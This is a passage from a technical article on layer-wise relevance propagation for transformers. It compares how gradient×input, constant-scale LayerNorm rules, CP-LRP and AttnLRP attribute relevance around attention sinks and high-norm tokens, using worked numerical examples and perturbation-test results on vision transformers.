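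*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves the same limit for the entries of a single vector, the case that matters here, and traces it to division in general. Suppose two functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal the sum of their inputs and biases, each multiplied by the corresponding derivative. For the product $f_1 f_2$, that sum is twice the output, as in the earlier example $x_1 x_2$. For the quotient $f_1/f_2$, the numerator contributes $f_1/f_2$ and the denominator $-f_1/f_2$, so the sum is exactly zero. LayerNorm's denominator does not quite meet the condition because of $\epsilon$, so the paper treats it in a separate proof.

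Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, has the same problem if the baseline is zero. Every point on the straight path from zero to $x$ has the same direction as $x$, so the output changes only very close to zero, where the variance is comparable to $\epsilon$. An exact integral would capture that change, but Mehri and colleagues prove that a sum over a fixed number of steps (they use 50 in practice) goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The proof covers LayerNorm alone. In a whole network, the path usually starts from a blank image, and biases and position embeddings keep the tokens away from zero.

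### Holding the scale constant

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to compute $s$ as usual and then treat it as a fixed number during the backward pass. LayerNorm becomes a linear map with weights $(\delta_{ci} - 1/D)/s$, and the ε-rule for linear layers applies directly:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_c \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ci} - \tfrac{1}{D})}{x_c - \mu}\, R(y_c).$$

The scale appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. For each $c$, the numerators sum over $i$ to $x_c - \mu$, so the inputs together receive exactly the output's relevance. The learned gain acts as a fixed weight, and the learned bias takes a share of the relevance, as in any linear layer.

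Nobody needs to program this formula. In PyTorch, the usual software for such models, a call to `detach()` makes the backward pass treat a quantity as a constant:

`y = (x - mean) / sqrt(var + eps).detach()`

The modified code leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and ordinary gradient×input on it yields the LRP scores. The code uses the model's own mean and variance, so it is correct for vision transformers no matter how one describes the averages.

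Ali and colleagues applied this rule and the attention rule to two trained transformers, then compared the total relevance with the output score. The total nearly matched the score, and they attributed the remaining gap to biases. Gradient×input did much worse, and its totals were almost anticorrelated with the output for a model that classifies handwritten digits.

The change has to reach every normalization layer. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended AttnLRP to five vision models that process images at several resolutions, at first without rules for the layers that reduce resolution. In four of the models, the relevance at the input summed to 0.00 times the logit, and in the fifth to 3.08 times. One cause of such failures is that a common model library defines variants of LayerNorm that bypass a modification of the parent class without raising an error. Nishankar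 and colleagues now abort the run if any unmodified normalization layer executes. With their full set of rules, the sums were between 0.13 and 0.77. They fell short of 1 mainly because of a different rule used in convolutions and at the patch embedding.

The problem was not visible in the heatmaps. In the four models whose scores summed to zero, the highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 93% of images. A localization test cannot detect the collapse because scores that sum to zero still have a maximum. The collapse does not imply that the maps ranked the pixels badly.

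### Three arguments for the rule

Achtibat and colleagues keep the rule in AttnLRP and set out to derive it from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen reference point by a straight line. An expansion at the actual token is useless because the linear part vanishes, as the conservation result implies. They expand at the zero vector instead. There the derivative of $y_c$ with respect to every other channel is zero, and the derivative with respect to its own channel is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ (the paper prints $1/\epsilon$, which does not affect the conclusion):

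$$y_c = \frac{\tilde x_c}{\sqrt{\epsilon}} + \tilde b_c .$$

The remainder $\tilde b_c$ is the difference between $y_c$ and the linear part. Since only one input appears in the linear part, Achtibat and colleagues assign the remainder to that input too. The input then receives all of $y_c$'s relevance, as it does under the constant-scale rule at the division step.

This derivation is weaker than it looks because the expansion is a very poor approximation to LayerNorm at any real token. For a centered channel value of 3, a variance of 5 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the true output is 1.34 while the linear part is 3,000, so the remainder has to be about −2,999. The expansion gives a reason to pair each output with its own channel, but the rest of the rule comes from the decision about how to treat the remainder.

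Mehri and colleagues use completeness to justify the rule. They write the division as $\tilde x_c \cdot (1/s)$ and hold $1/s$ constant. A product with one constant factor is complete whenever the other factor is complete, which proves that the rule conserves relevance. They report better scores in perturbation tests, as do Ali and colleagues.

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attribution method for vision transformers, gives the clearest account of what the rule leaves out. It writes a layer as a matrix that depends on the input, $F(X) = L(X)\,X$, plus a bias. The layer's derivative then has two parts. The first is $L(X)$, which the paper calls the effective transformation, and the second comes from the change in $L$ as $X$ changes, which it calls operator variation. Holding the scale constant keeps the first part and drops the second. *DAVE* drops operator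 variation deliberately, arguing that it is unstable under small changes to the image and that the aim is to explain the transformation the network applied, not its sensitivity. On this reading, the constant-scale rule takes the scale as given and divides up the result, without accounting for how each channel helped to set the scale.

Other rules also conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues discuss an earlier one by Voita and colleagues, who expanded at the actual token and spread the remainder equally over the channels. Under that rule, a channel with value zero can receive relevance, and the next step back then divides by zero.

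### A four-channel example

The example below uses a made-up token with four channels, $(3, 1, -1, -3)$, which have mean 0 and variance 5. The output of interest is the first normalized channel, $3/\sqrt{5} = 1.342$. The last column gives each channel's true effect, which is the original output minus the output after setting that channel to zero and recomputing the mean and variance.

| Channel value | Exact gradient×input | Constant-scale rule | Leave-one-out effect |
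|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| 1 | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| −3 | −0.27 | 0.34 | −0.18 |
| Sum before rounding | 0 | 1.342 | 0.57 |

As the derivations require, exact gradient×input sums to zero and the constant-scale rule sums to the output. However, exact gradient×input is closer to the leave-one-out effect for three of the four channels. The rule gives the last channel the wrong sign because it includes the change in the mean but not the change in the scale. Setting that channel to zero raises the mean, which lowers the output, but it also reduces the scale from 2.24 to 1.48, which raises the output by more.

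The comparison reverses for the token as a whole. Setting all four channels to zero reduces the output from 1.342 to 0. The constant-scale rule predicts this drop exactly, while gradient×input predicts no change.

Multiplying the token by 100 shrinks every derivative by a factor of 100 and increases every channel value by the same factor, so neither set of scores changes. A large norm alone therefore does not make gradient×input scores become very large at a LayerNorm. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove a corresponding bound for RMSNorm, the variant of LayerNorm without mean subtraction that most language models use. On the backward pass, the layer can amplify a gradient by a factor of at most the largest gain divided by the token's root-mean-square size.

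The omitted scale effect matters more when one channel is enormous, as in a high-norm token. In a second constructed token with 768 channels, one channel has the value 400, and the others have mean 0 and variance 1. The output is the normalized value of an ordinary channel whose raw value is 2. With the enormous channel, the scale is 14.5 and the output is 0.10. Without it, the output would be 2.00, so the channel's leave-one-out effect is −1.90. Gradient×input assigns the channel −0.14. The constant-scale rule assigns it −0.04, all of which comes from the channel's small influence on the mean. Neither method captures how a massive activation suppresses the rest of its token, and the rule does slightly worse.

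### Replacing one token with another

Scores can become far too large when used to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, as in attribution patching. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP rules, including this one. The first token below is again $(3, 1, -1, -3)$, and the output is still the first normalized channel.

| Replacement | True change | Exact gradient | Constant-scale rule |
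|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,1,-1,-3) \to (-3,1,1,1)$ | −3.07 | −0.54 | −2.68 |
| $(3,1,-1,-3) \to (-300,100,100,100)$ | −3.07 | −53.7 | −135.5 |
| $(-300,100,100,100) \to (3,1,-1,-3)$ | +3.07 | 0 | 1.75 |

The first two replacements are identical after LayerNorm, so they have the same true effect. Both estimates still depend on the length of the new token, which LayerNorm removes. With four channels, no normalized value can exceed $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ in magnitude, so changes of −53.7 and −135.5 are impossible.

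The constant-scale estimate is $(x'_c - \mu')/s - y_c$, the new token's centered value divided by the *old* token's scale, minus the old output. The estimate is good if the two tokens have similar scales, and in the first row it is much better than the exact gradient's estimate. If the new token is a hundred times longer, the constant-scale estimate divides −300 by 2.24 instead of 173.

In the reverse direction, the error is an underestimate. The long token's first channel is already at the lower limit of −1.73, where the output is flat in every direction, so the exact gradient is zero. The constant-scale rule gives 1.75. It correctly removes the old output of −1.73, but it divides the new value of 3 by the old scale of 173, so the new value adds almost nothing.

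When researchers patch between images, a high-norm token can replace an ordinary one or the reverse, because high-norm tokens appear at different positions in different images. The rule corrects the sum of the scores but does not guarantee a better estimate of a replacement's effect. It more than doubles the error when a token with a very high norm replaces an ordinary one.

### The residual stream

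In a real network, the residual stream bypasses LayerNorm, so a token's gradient×input is not exactly zero. LayerNorm's scale invariance determines what it measures.

Let $z$ be a token's vector before an attention or MLP step, $u$ what the step adds to it, and $z' = z + u$ the result. Lengthening $z$ slightly does not alter its normalized copy, so the step adds the same $u$ as before, here and at every other token. Only the direct path contributes to the score:

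$$z \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = z \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z'} = z' \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z'} - u \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z'} .$$

The same equation applies to $z'$ at the next step, and so on up to the output. There the remaining term is zero: patch tokens no longer affect the logit, and the class token passes through a final LayerNorm. Apart from $\epsilon$, this leaves

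$$z \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = - \sum_{k} u_k \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} ,$$

where $k$ runs over all later steps, $u_k$ is what step $k$ adds to this token, and $z_k$ is the token just after that addition. A token's gradient×input is minus the total gradient×input of everything that later layers write onto it. If they write nothing onto a patch, its score is zero, even if every other token draws on its key and value.

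A constructed example shows how a token's norm affects its attribution. Suppose the token is $(3, 1, -1, -3)$ and a later layer adds a fixed $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$. After the next LayerNorm, the first channel is 0.82. Without the original token it would be −1, so the token's leave-one-out effect is 1.82. Gradient×input gives 0.54 and the constant-scale rule gives 1.22. If the original token is multiplied by 100 and the addition stays the same, the leave-one-out effect rises to 2.34 and the constant-scale rule gives 1.34, but gradient×input falls to 0.0045. This is because the addition barely changes the direction of such a large token, and gradient×input measures only that change. With a residual stream, the collapse therefore affects high-norm tokens more than ordinary ones, and in this example the constant-scale rule corrects much of the error.

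Chen and colleagues' measurements on language models agree with the gradient part of this argument, although they used gradients of the training loss instead of a logit. At the first token, which is usually the attention sink, the gradient arriving at the normalized input of attention was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens, because so many later tokens attend to the sink. The normalization layer then shrank this gradient most where the token's vector was longest, while the direct path carried its own gradient unchanged. The overall gradient in the residual stream therefore changed little in most layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn massive activations to damp these gradients. When they trained models with another way to damp the gradients, the attention sinks remained but the massive activations largely disappeared. Their theory assumes that tokens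 attend only to earlier ones, which is not true in a vision transformer.

### The MLP that writes the large activation

A patch's content determines whether the register neurons fire and turn it into a high-norm token, but gradient×input attributes almost none of this effect to the content. The gradient along the direct path is small because later LayerNorms have divided it by the large scale. The gradient through the MLP cancels over the token's channels at the MLP's own LayerNorm. The normalized value is also saturated. In the 768-channel token, raising the very large entry from 400 to 440 moves its normalized value only from 27.63 to 27.64. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) documents this effect in the language model Llama 2 7B, where tokens with massive activations become nearly identical after normalization. A derivative at such a point contains hardly any information about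 what would happen if the MLP had not fired at all.

The constant-scale rule divides the high-norm token's relevance between the earlier content and the MLP's output in proportion to what each contributed. Where later layers rely on the channels with enormous values, nearly all of the relevance goes to the MLP, then back through its neurons to the ordinary entries that activated them. The relevance stays at the same patch, and the patch's total changes only by what the biases absorb. The rule thus treats the high-norm token as partly the product of the patch's own content, and credits that content in an amount set by the relevance arriving from later layers.

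Gradient×input can also become very large when a token has a large norm and a later layer cancels most of it. Suppose a token is $(-300, 100, 100, 100)$, an MLP adds $(303, -99, -101, -103)$, and the next LayerNorm reads the sum, $(3, 1, -1, -3)$. Lengthening the token by 1% would leave 1% of it uncancelled, which is about as large as the sum itself. Gradient×input assigns −53.7 to the token and +53.7 to the MLP's output, but the +53.7 vanishes at the MLP's own LayerNorm, so the token is left with −53.7 for an output of 1.34. The constant-scale rule assigns −134.2 to the token and +135.5 to the MLP's output. It then passes the +135.5 back through the MLP to the same token, so the token's total is 1.34 if there are no biases.

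Jiang and colleagues found that a trained model, DINOv2 ViT-L, removes its large activations in the last layer. A cancellation in the last MLP is harmless for a classifier that uses only the class token, because the patch tokens no longer affect the output. It could matter if the classifier also averages the patch tokens or if the model cancels the activations earlier.

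## Attention: weights held constant or given relevance

Only attention moves relevance between tokens, so the attention rule affects how much of the class token's relevance reaches a high-norm patch. CP-LRP and AttnLRP use different attention rules.

CP-LRP and AttnLRP both hold the LayerNorm scale constant, but only CP-LRP also holds the attention weights constant. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes a game-theoretic attribution method, puts DAVE in the same group as CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues, who introduced AttnLRP, recommend skipping the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters, so a heatmap labelled "AttnLRP" may come from code that assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

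### The covariance term

For a single query token $i$ in one attention head, the weights are $A_{ij}$, the values $v_j$ and the output $o_i$, as before. The softmax inputs, $S_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, are called attention logits and are distinct from the class logit $f$. Gradient×input gives the output the score $R(o_i) = o_i \cdot g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to $o_i$.

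The values alone account for the full score $o_i \cdot g_i$. The gradient at $v_j$ is $A_{ij}\, g_i$, so the scores of the values sum to $\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j \cdot g_i = o_i \cdot g_i$. Any score the queries and keys receive is added to this total.

They do receive something, because raising $S_{ij}$ increases the weight on token $j$ and takes weight from all the others:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial S_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\cdot g_i .$$

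This is positive when token $j$'s value pushes $f$ up by more than the head's current output does. Since $S_{ij}$ is proportional to the key and also to the query, the scores of all the keys sum to $\sum_j S_{ij}\, \partial f/\partial S_{ij}$, and the query's score is the same sum again. Written out, the sum is a covariance between attention logits and values, with each token counted according to its attention weight:

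$$\mathrm{Cov}_i(S, v) = \sum_j A_{ij} S_{ij} v_j - \Big(\sum_j A_{ij} S_{ij}\Big)\, o_i .$$

The total for the head is therefore

$$\sum R(\text{values, keys, query}) = R(o_i) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_i(S, v)\cdot g_i .$$

Ali and colleagues proved this result assuming that the attention-weighted averages of the attention logits and of the attended vectors are zero. The assumption is unnecessary, because each of the two extra terms in their general version equals this covariance whatever those averages are.

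The covariance is zero if all the attention logits are equal, or if all the values contribute equally to $f$. It is positive for a head that attends most to the tokens that raise $f$, and such a head gets too much relevance. It is typically negative for a head that puts most of its attention on a token that contributes little to $f$. Ali and colleagues therefore warn that some heads may be over- or underrepresented in the explanation.

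This is a milder failure than the one at LayerNorm, where nearly all the relevance disappears every time. Ali and colleagues tested the two repairs separately on text classifiers by adding the words of a text in order of relevance and measuring how quickly the correct class became probable. Most of the improvement came from the LayerNorm repair. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, gradient×input scored 0.847, the attention repair alone 0.855, the LayerNorm repair alone 0.907 and both together 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attention repair alone lowered the score slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911. It helped more with emotions in tweets, where adding it to the LayerNorm repair raised the score from 0.735 to 0.750.

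### Holding the weights constant

Ali and colleagues' repair is to compute the attention weights as usual and then treat them as fixed numbers. The head becomes a linear layer from values to outputs, and the ε-rule applies. For channel $c$ of the value at token $j$,

$$R(v_{jc}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\, v_{jc}}{o_{ic}}\, R(o_{ic}) .$$

In code, this again takes only a `detach()`, this time on the attention weights. The values receive all of the output's relevance, and the queries and keys receive none. Ali and colleagues note that query tokens therefore appear disconnected from the tokens that supply them with information. In support of the rule, they cite earlier work on LSTMs, recurrent networks in which one number gates another, where the same treatment had worked better than gradient methods. Arras and colleagues call it the signal-take-all rule, because all the relevance goes to the gated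 signal and none to the gate.

Under this rule, a token whose value is zero gets no relevance from the head, however strongly its key affects the other tokens' weights. Sinks can still get high scores from CP-LRP, as Achtibat and colleagues show with one prompt, in which the language model Llama 2-7B answers a question about the 1922 Everest expedition. CP-LRP put strong relevance on the start-of-sequence token, the usual sink in such models, while AttnLRP concentrated relevance on the correct answer in the text. A sink's value may be small without being zero, and a small value times a large weight can add up over many queries and heads.

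### Sending relevance through the weights

AttnLRP handles an attention head in three steps, going backwards.

1. *From the output to weights and values.* Each output channel is a sum of products $A_{ij} v_{jc}$. The ε-rule divides the channel's relevance among these products according to their size, and each product then gives half of its share to the weight and half to the value:

$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_c \frac{A_{ij}\, v_{jc}}{2\, o_{ic}}\, R(o_{ic}), \qquad R(v_{jc}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}\, v_{jc}}{2\, o_{ic}}\, R(o_{ic}) .$$

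2. *From weights to attention logits.* Each attention logit receives

$$R(S_{ij}) = S_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij} \sum_m R(A_{im})\Big) .$$

3. *From attention logits to queries and keys.* An attention logit is again a sum of products, $q_{ic} k_{jc}/\sqrt{d}$, so the rule from step 1 applies once more and gives half to the query and half to the key.

The 2 in the denominator keeps the total relevance constant. Applying the ordinary ε-rule to the weights and values separately would assign the full relevance to each, doubling the total. Achtibat and colleagues find this mistake in some earlier versions of LRP for transformers.

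The equal split has two justifications. A first-order Taylor expansion of a product of $N$ factors, made at their actual values, credits each factor with the whole product. These contributions sum to $N$ times the product, so the expansion also has a negative bias term, and spreading that bias evenly leaves each factor with $1/N$ of the product. The Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives the same result when absent factors are set to zero. This is reasonable for a product of two numbers that can vary independently. But the attention weights for one query must sum to one, so removing a token cannot set its weight to zero and leave the other weights unchanged.

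The softmax rule in step 2 comes from the same kind of expansion, made at the actual attention logits. For a single query, dropping the index $i$, the softmax becomes

$$A_j = A_j\Big(S_j - \sum_m A_m S_m\Big) + \tilde b_j ,$$

where $\tilde b_j$ is whatever the linear part fails to explain. AttnLRP lets this bias keep its share of the relevance. Arras and colleagues prove that the resulting rule is nothing but gradient×input for the softmax, so programmers can leave that layer alone and change only the two products:

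`o = 0.5 * (A @ v) + (0.5 * (A @ v)).detach()`

The output is unchanged, but the gradient through the product is half as large.

From this it's a short step to a direct comparison. For the same gradient $g_i$ arriving at the head's output, AttnLRP gives the values half of what gradient×input gives them. It gives queries and keys a quarter, since their relevance passes through both halved products. With $C = \mathrm{Cov}_i(S,v)\cdot g_i$, the scores for one query token are:

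| Method | Values | Keys | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | $R(o_i)$ | $C$ | $C$ | $R(o_i) + 2C$ |
| Constant-attention rule | $R(o_i)$ | 0 | 0 | $R(o_i)$ |
| AttnLRP | $\tfrac12 R(o_i)$ | $\tfrac14 C$ | $\tfrac14 C$ | $\tfrac12 R(o_i) + \tfrac12 C$ |

The relevance that AttnLRP assigns sums to the output's relevance only if $C = R(o_i)$. A head that attends equally to every token has $C = 0$, so half of its relevance is lost.

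### Whether the softmax should have a bias

Achtibat and colleagues do not regard that relevance as missing. When every attention logit is zero, the softmax still returns $1/N$ for each of $N$ tokens. The network therefore attends to the tokens even with no evidence for choosing among them, and this default resembles the bias of a linear layer, which contributes to the output regardless of the input. On their view, strict conservation suits operations that map zero to zero, such as a product, but not the softmax. They read Ali and colleagues as holding the opposite, that a linear account of a nonlinear function should normally have no bias term. Ali and colleagues did design their own rules to conserve total relevance.

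Conserving relevance at the softmax can also cause a practical problem. Earlier versions of LRP did this either by passing each weight's relevance straight to its attention logit or by spreading the bias evenly over the logits. A logit of zero can then receive relevance, which causes the same division by zero as Voita and colleagues' rule for LayerNorm. In the Everest example, both variants produced scores as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP and CP-LRP scores stayed between −4 and 4. Leaving the bias out can reverse the signs of scores.

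These failures are evidence against particular ways of conserving relevance inside the softmax, but not against CP-LRP, which conserves relevance and stays stable because it passes no relevance into the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP leaves queries and keys unexplained, and that its scores are less faithful as a result.

The comparison with a linear layer's bias is only partly right. It supports a bias of $1/N$ per weight, but the actual $\tilde b_j$ also contains the error of the linear approximation, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge. For three tokens with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the default would be 0.33 each, but with the attention logits from the example below, the bias terms are 0.47, 0.27 and 0.27. So the bias absorbs some relevance because the network would have attended to these tokens anyway, and some because the linear approximation fits the softmax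 badly.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to propagating relevance through the softmax. The first is that when attention logits are equal, LRP spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, even if removing any of them would change almost nothing. This applies to the variants that distribute the bias, but not to AttnLRP's own rule, which multiplies by the attention logit and so returns zero when all the logits are zero. The second is that a linear approximation at the current attention logits can miss the large change caused by removing an input, an error that can be serious when the input is an attention sink.

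### A constructed sink

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with scalar values 0, 1 and 2. The first is a sink with weight 0.8, and the others have weight 0.1 each. These numbers are made up, though the maps of OpenCLIP's values suggest that a sink's value is near zero. The output is $0.8\cdot 0 + 0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 2 = 0.3$, which for simplicity is also the quantity to explain.

Without the sink, the two remaining tokens share all the attention equally and the output rises to 1.5, so the sink's leave-one-out effect is $0.3 - 1.5 = -1.2$. The sink adds nothing to the output directly, but it changes the output far more than either of the other tokens does because it draws attention away from them.

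To apply AttnLRP, one also needs the attention logits. The values $(\ln 8, 0, 0)$, with $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, produce these weights. The results are:

| Token | Weight | Value | Constant-attention rule | AttnLRP, through the value | AttnLRP, through the attention logit | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.20 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.08 |
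| Ordinary | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.19 |

The constant-attention rule approximates the true effect for the two ordinary tokens but gives the sink zero relevance. Under AttnLRP, the three weights first receive 0, 0.05 and 0.10, a total of 0.15. The softmax rule then gives the sink's attention logit $2.08 \times (0 - 0.8 \times 0.15) = -0.25$, which has the right sign but is about a fifth the size of the true effect. Half of this relevance goes to the query, which belongs to the token doing the attending, so only about −0.12 reaches the sink's key. All the scores sum to −0.10 for an output of 0.3, and the softmax bias absorbs the other 0.40.

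Gradient×input gives the sink's key −0.50, closer to −1.2 than the score from either LRP rule. But it also gives the query −0.50, so its scores sum to −0.70.

For a single head, there is an exact formula to compare these scores with. If token $j$ disappears and the other weights grow in proportion, its effect is

$$\frac{A_j\,(v_j - o)}{1 - A_j} .$$

The numerator is the derivative with respect to the token's attention logit. Gradient×input and AttnLRP both start from this derivative, which is −0.24 for the sink, but they multiply it by the attention logit, 2.08, instead of the exact factor $1/(1 - A_j)$, which is 5. AttnLRP then also halves the result at the product.

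The mismatch grows with the strength of the sink. If the sink's weight is 0.98 and the others have 0.01 each, removing it raises the output from 0.03 to 1.5, an effect of −1.47. AttnLRP assigns its attention logit, now 4.58, a relevance of only −0.07. This score is almost three quarters smaller than before, even though the true effect is larger, because the softmax is nearly flat at that point. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax gradient vanishes when one weight approaches one, but consider this harmless inside attention because half the relevance still flows to the values. However, a sink whose value is zero receives no relevance through its value either.

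The sign of the sink's −0.25 depends on which constant is added to all three attention logits. Adding a constant does not change the weights, the output, the leave-one-out effects or AttnLRP's total of −0.25 for the logits, but it does change how AttnLRP divides that total among the tokens. With logits of $(0, -\ln 8, -\ln 8)$, the sink's logit gets 0 and those of the ordinary tokens get −0.07 and −0.18. Subtracting 3 from each of the original logits instead changes the sink's share to +0.11. The example shows that AttnLRP *can* register a sink's suppressing effect, but not how large the score would be in a trained network.

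If a constant added to every key in a trained network comes from the key map's learned bias, that bias absorbs the difference in relevance, and the tokens' scores don't change. If every token's own vector contributes the same component to its key, the component raises all the attention logits for a query equally and so has no influence on attention. AttnLRP still assigns relevance to this component, positive at some tokens and negative at others. The constant-attention rule avoids this because it assigns no relevance to keys.

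Achtibat and colleagues also suggest a different softmax rule for vision transformers, whose heatmaps are noisier than those of language models. It counts only positive contributions to each attention weight:

$$R(S_j) = \sum_m \frac{(J_{mj} S_j)^+}{\sum_n (J_{mn} S_n)^+ + \tilde b_m^+}\, R(A_m), \qquad J_{mj} = \frac{\partial A_m}{\partial S_j},$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. In the constructed example, the sink's attention logit contributes positively only to the sink's own weight, which holds no relevance. Its contributions to the other two weights are negative, so the rule drops them, and the sink gets exactly zero. The cheaper alternative they recommend, skipping the softmax, also gives it zero. Of AttnLRP's three options for a vision transformer, only the original softmax rule gives this sink a negative score.

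### The order of multiplication

You and colleagues further object to the equal split rather than the softmax. They prove that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two programs computing the same function receive the same explanation. Their proof uses $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 and output 24.

If a program computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the last multiplication assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which is split equally between its factors, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. Computing $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$ instead gives 12, 6 and 6. The function, its output and its gradients are the same in both cases. The leave-one-out effects are also the same, since setting any input to zero removes the whole 24.

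As in the two-factor case, no conservative method could match those effects, but a conservative method need not depend on how the factors are grouped. Achtibat et al.'s own rule for a product of $N$ factors would give 8 to each input if applied to all three at once. You et al. propose a similar remedy, treating larger blocks of attention as single units, but they don't develop it in detail.

The same ambiguity occurs in linear attention, a variant without the softmax. A program can multiply queries by keys and then by values, or keys by values and then by queries. You et al. built both versions with shared weights and trained them to recognize small images of handwritten digits. Although the two networks compute the same function, their AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79, while leave-one-out effects and Integrated Gradients agreed perfectly. The constant-attention rule also has a difficulty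 here, because the second version never computes attention weights to hold constant.

In standard attention, the two products cannot be regrouped because the softmax lies between them. You et al. therefore suggest only that standard attention may also violate the requirement. When ε is negligible, AttnLRP's scores are fixed fractions of gradient×input, so merging or separating the linear maps around the softmax does not change them. The example still explains why values get a half and queries and keys a quarter each. Values enter at the outer product, as does $x_3$, which gets 12 while the other two inputs get 6. The proportions reflect how deeply the products are nested, not how much each input matters. This is a reason not to interpret the relative sizes of a sink's value relevance and key relevance.

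You and colleagues also compare both methods with leave-one-out effects in the language model BERT, where CP-LRP agrees with them better than AttnLRP does.

### Implementations that change the rules

Newer software makes LRP easier to apply to unfamiliar architectures, but some of it changes how LRP handles attention. In HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues divide every attention design into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalizations or gates, and aggregation over tokens. Each kind has one rule, so a new design made of these parts needs no new derivation. HiLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors of a product, as AttnLRP does, but it treats the softmax as a normalization and so holds its denominator constant.

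The softmax divides $e^{S_{ij}}$ by the sum of such terms over all tokens. Treating this sum as constant applies LayerNorm's constant-scale rule to attention, and each weight then depends only on its own logit. A sink lowers the other tokens' weights by increasing the sum, so the rule misses this effect, just as it misses a massive activation's suppression of other channels at LayerNorm. In the constructed example, the sink's own weight holds no relevance, so its key gets zero.

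In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) propagate relevance through single tensor operations, such as additions and matrix products. Their DynamicLRP has rules for 47 of these operations, which cover 99.92% of the operations in 15 diverse models. Users can also enable AttnLRP's rules. Lee and Millan Arias set out to imitate AttnLRP in their vision transformer test, but they skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the product of weights and values, so the test treated queries and keys as CP-LRP does. Skipping the softmax also requires dropping the equal split of relevance between weights and values at that product. Otherwise, every attention layer loses the half assigned to the weights.

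They also suggest a different rule for addition that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms. The choice of rule matters for high-norm tokens because of the additions in the residual stream. In the earlier example, where an MLP adds 303 to a channel at −300, each term would get about half of the total relevance. The scores would no longer become enormous, but the term that pulled the channel down would get positive relevance, which is the same defect as in Bach and colleagues' counterexample.

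Achtibat and colleagues' library, LXT, stays closer to the published method. According to LXT's *Drop-in replacements* page, its matrix product applies the ε-rule and then the equal split, as in step 1 above. LXT supports vision transformers. Its list of supported models includes a warning for the language model Qwen 3: "Attribution skewed toward first token." In the Everest example, CP-LRP favoured the first token but AttnLRP did not, so sending relevance through the attention weights evidently does not determine how much a sink receives.

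## Perturbation tests of the rules on vision transformers

A perturbation test erases an image's patches in order of their attribution scores and tracks the model's output. If the scores rank the patches well, the output falls quickly when the test erases the highest-scoring patches first and slowly when it erases them last. In most such tests on vision transformers, the conservative rules beat gradient×input, sometimes by a wide margin. But the margin has several causes, and the tests provide only weak evidence about high-norm patches.

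### How the test works

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP and its competitors on 3,200 random ImageNet images. They set pixels to zero in order of relevance and recorded the logit after each of $N$ steps. They did this twice per image, once starting with the most relevant pixels and once with the least relevant, and took the area between the two curves:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left[f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{least first}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{most first}}\big)\right].$$

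With AttnLRP on ViT-B/16, the logit averages 7.67 when the least relevant pixels are perturbed first and 1.48 when the most relevant are perturbed first. The score is the difference, 6.19. A random order scores 0.01.

A photograph with half its pixels set to zero is unlike any in the training set, so the logit may fall because the image looks odd rather than because evidence is missing. Using both curves helps, since a drop that any erased image would cause lowers both and cancels in the difference. The result also depends on the replacement value. KernelSHAP, which estimates each region's effect from thousands of partly masked images, did better in this test when its own masks used a value of 0.5 than when they used 0.

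More importantly, the test uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score or adding 100 to each doesn't change the result. A perturbation test therefore can't check conservation, the property the LRP rules were built to restore. Gradient×input does poorly on the test only because it ranks the pixels poorly, not because its scores sum to almost zero at a LayerNorm.

### The γ-rule

The scores for three vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with 16- or 32-pixel patches, were:

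| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |

The γ-rule is a variant of the ε-rule for linear layers. With $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for the contribution of input $i$ to output $j$, and a positive output $z_j$, it assigns

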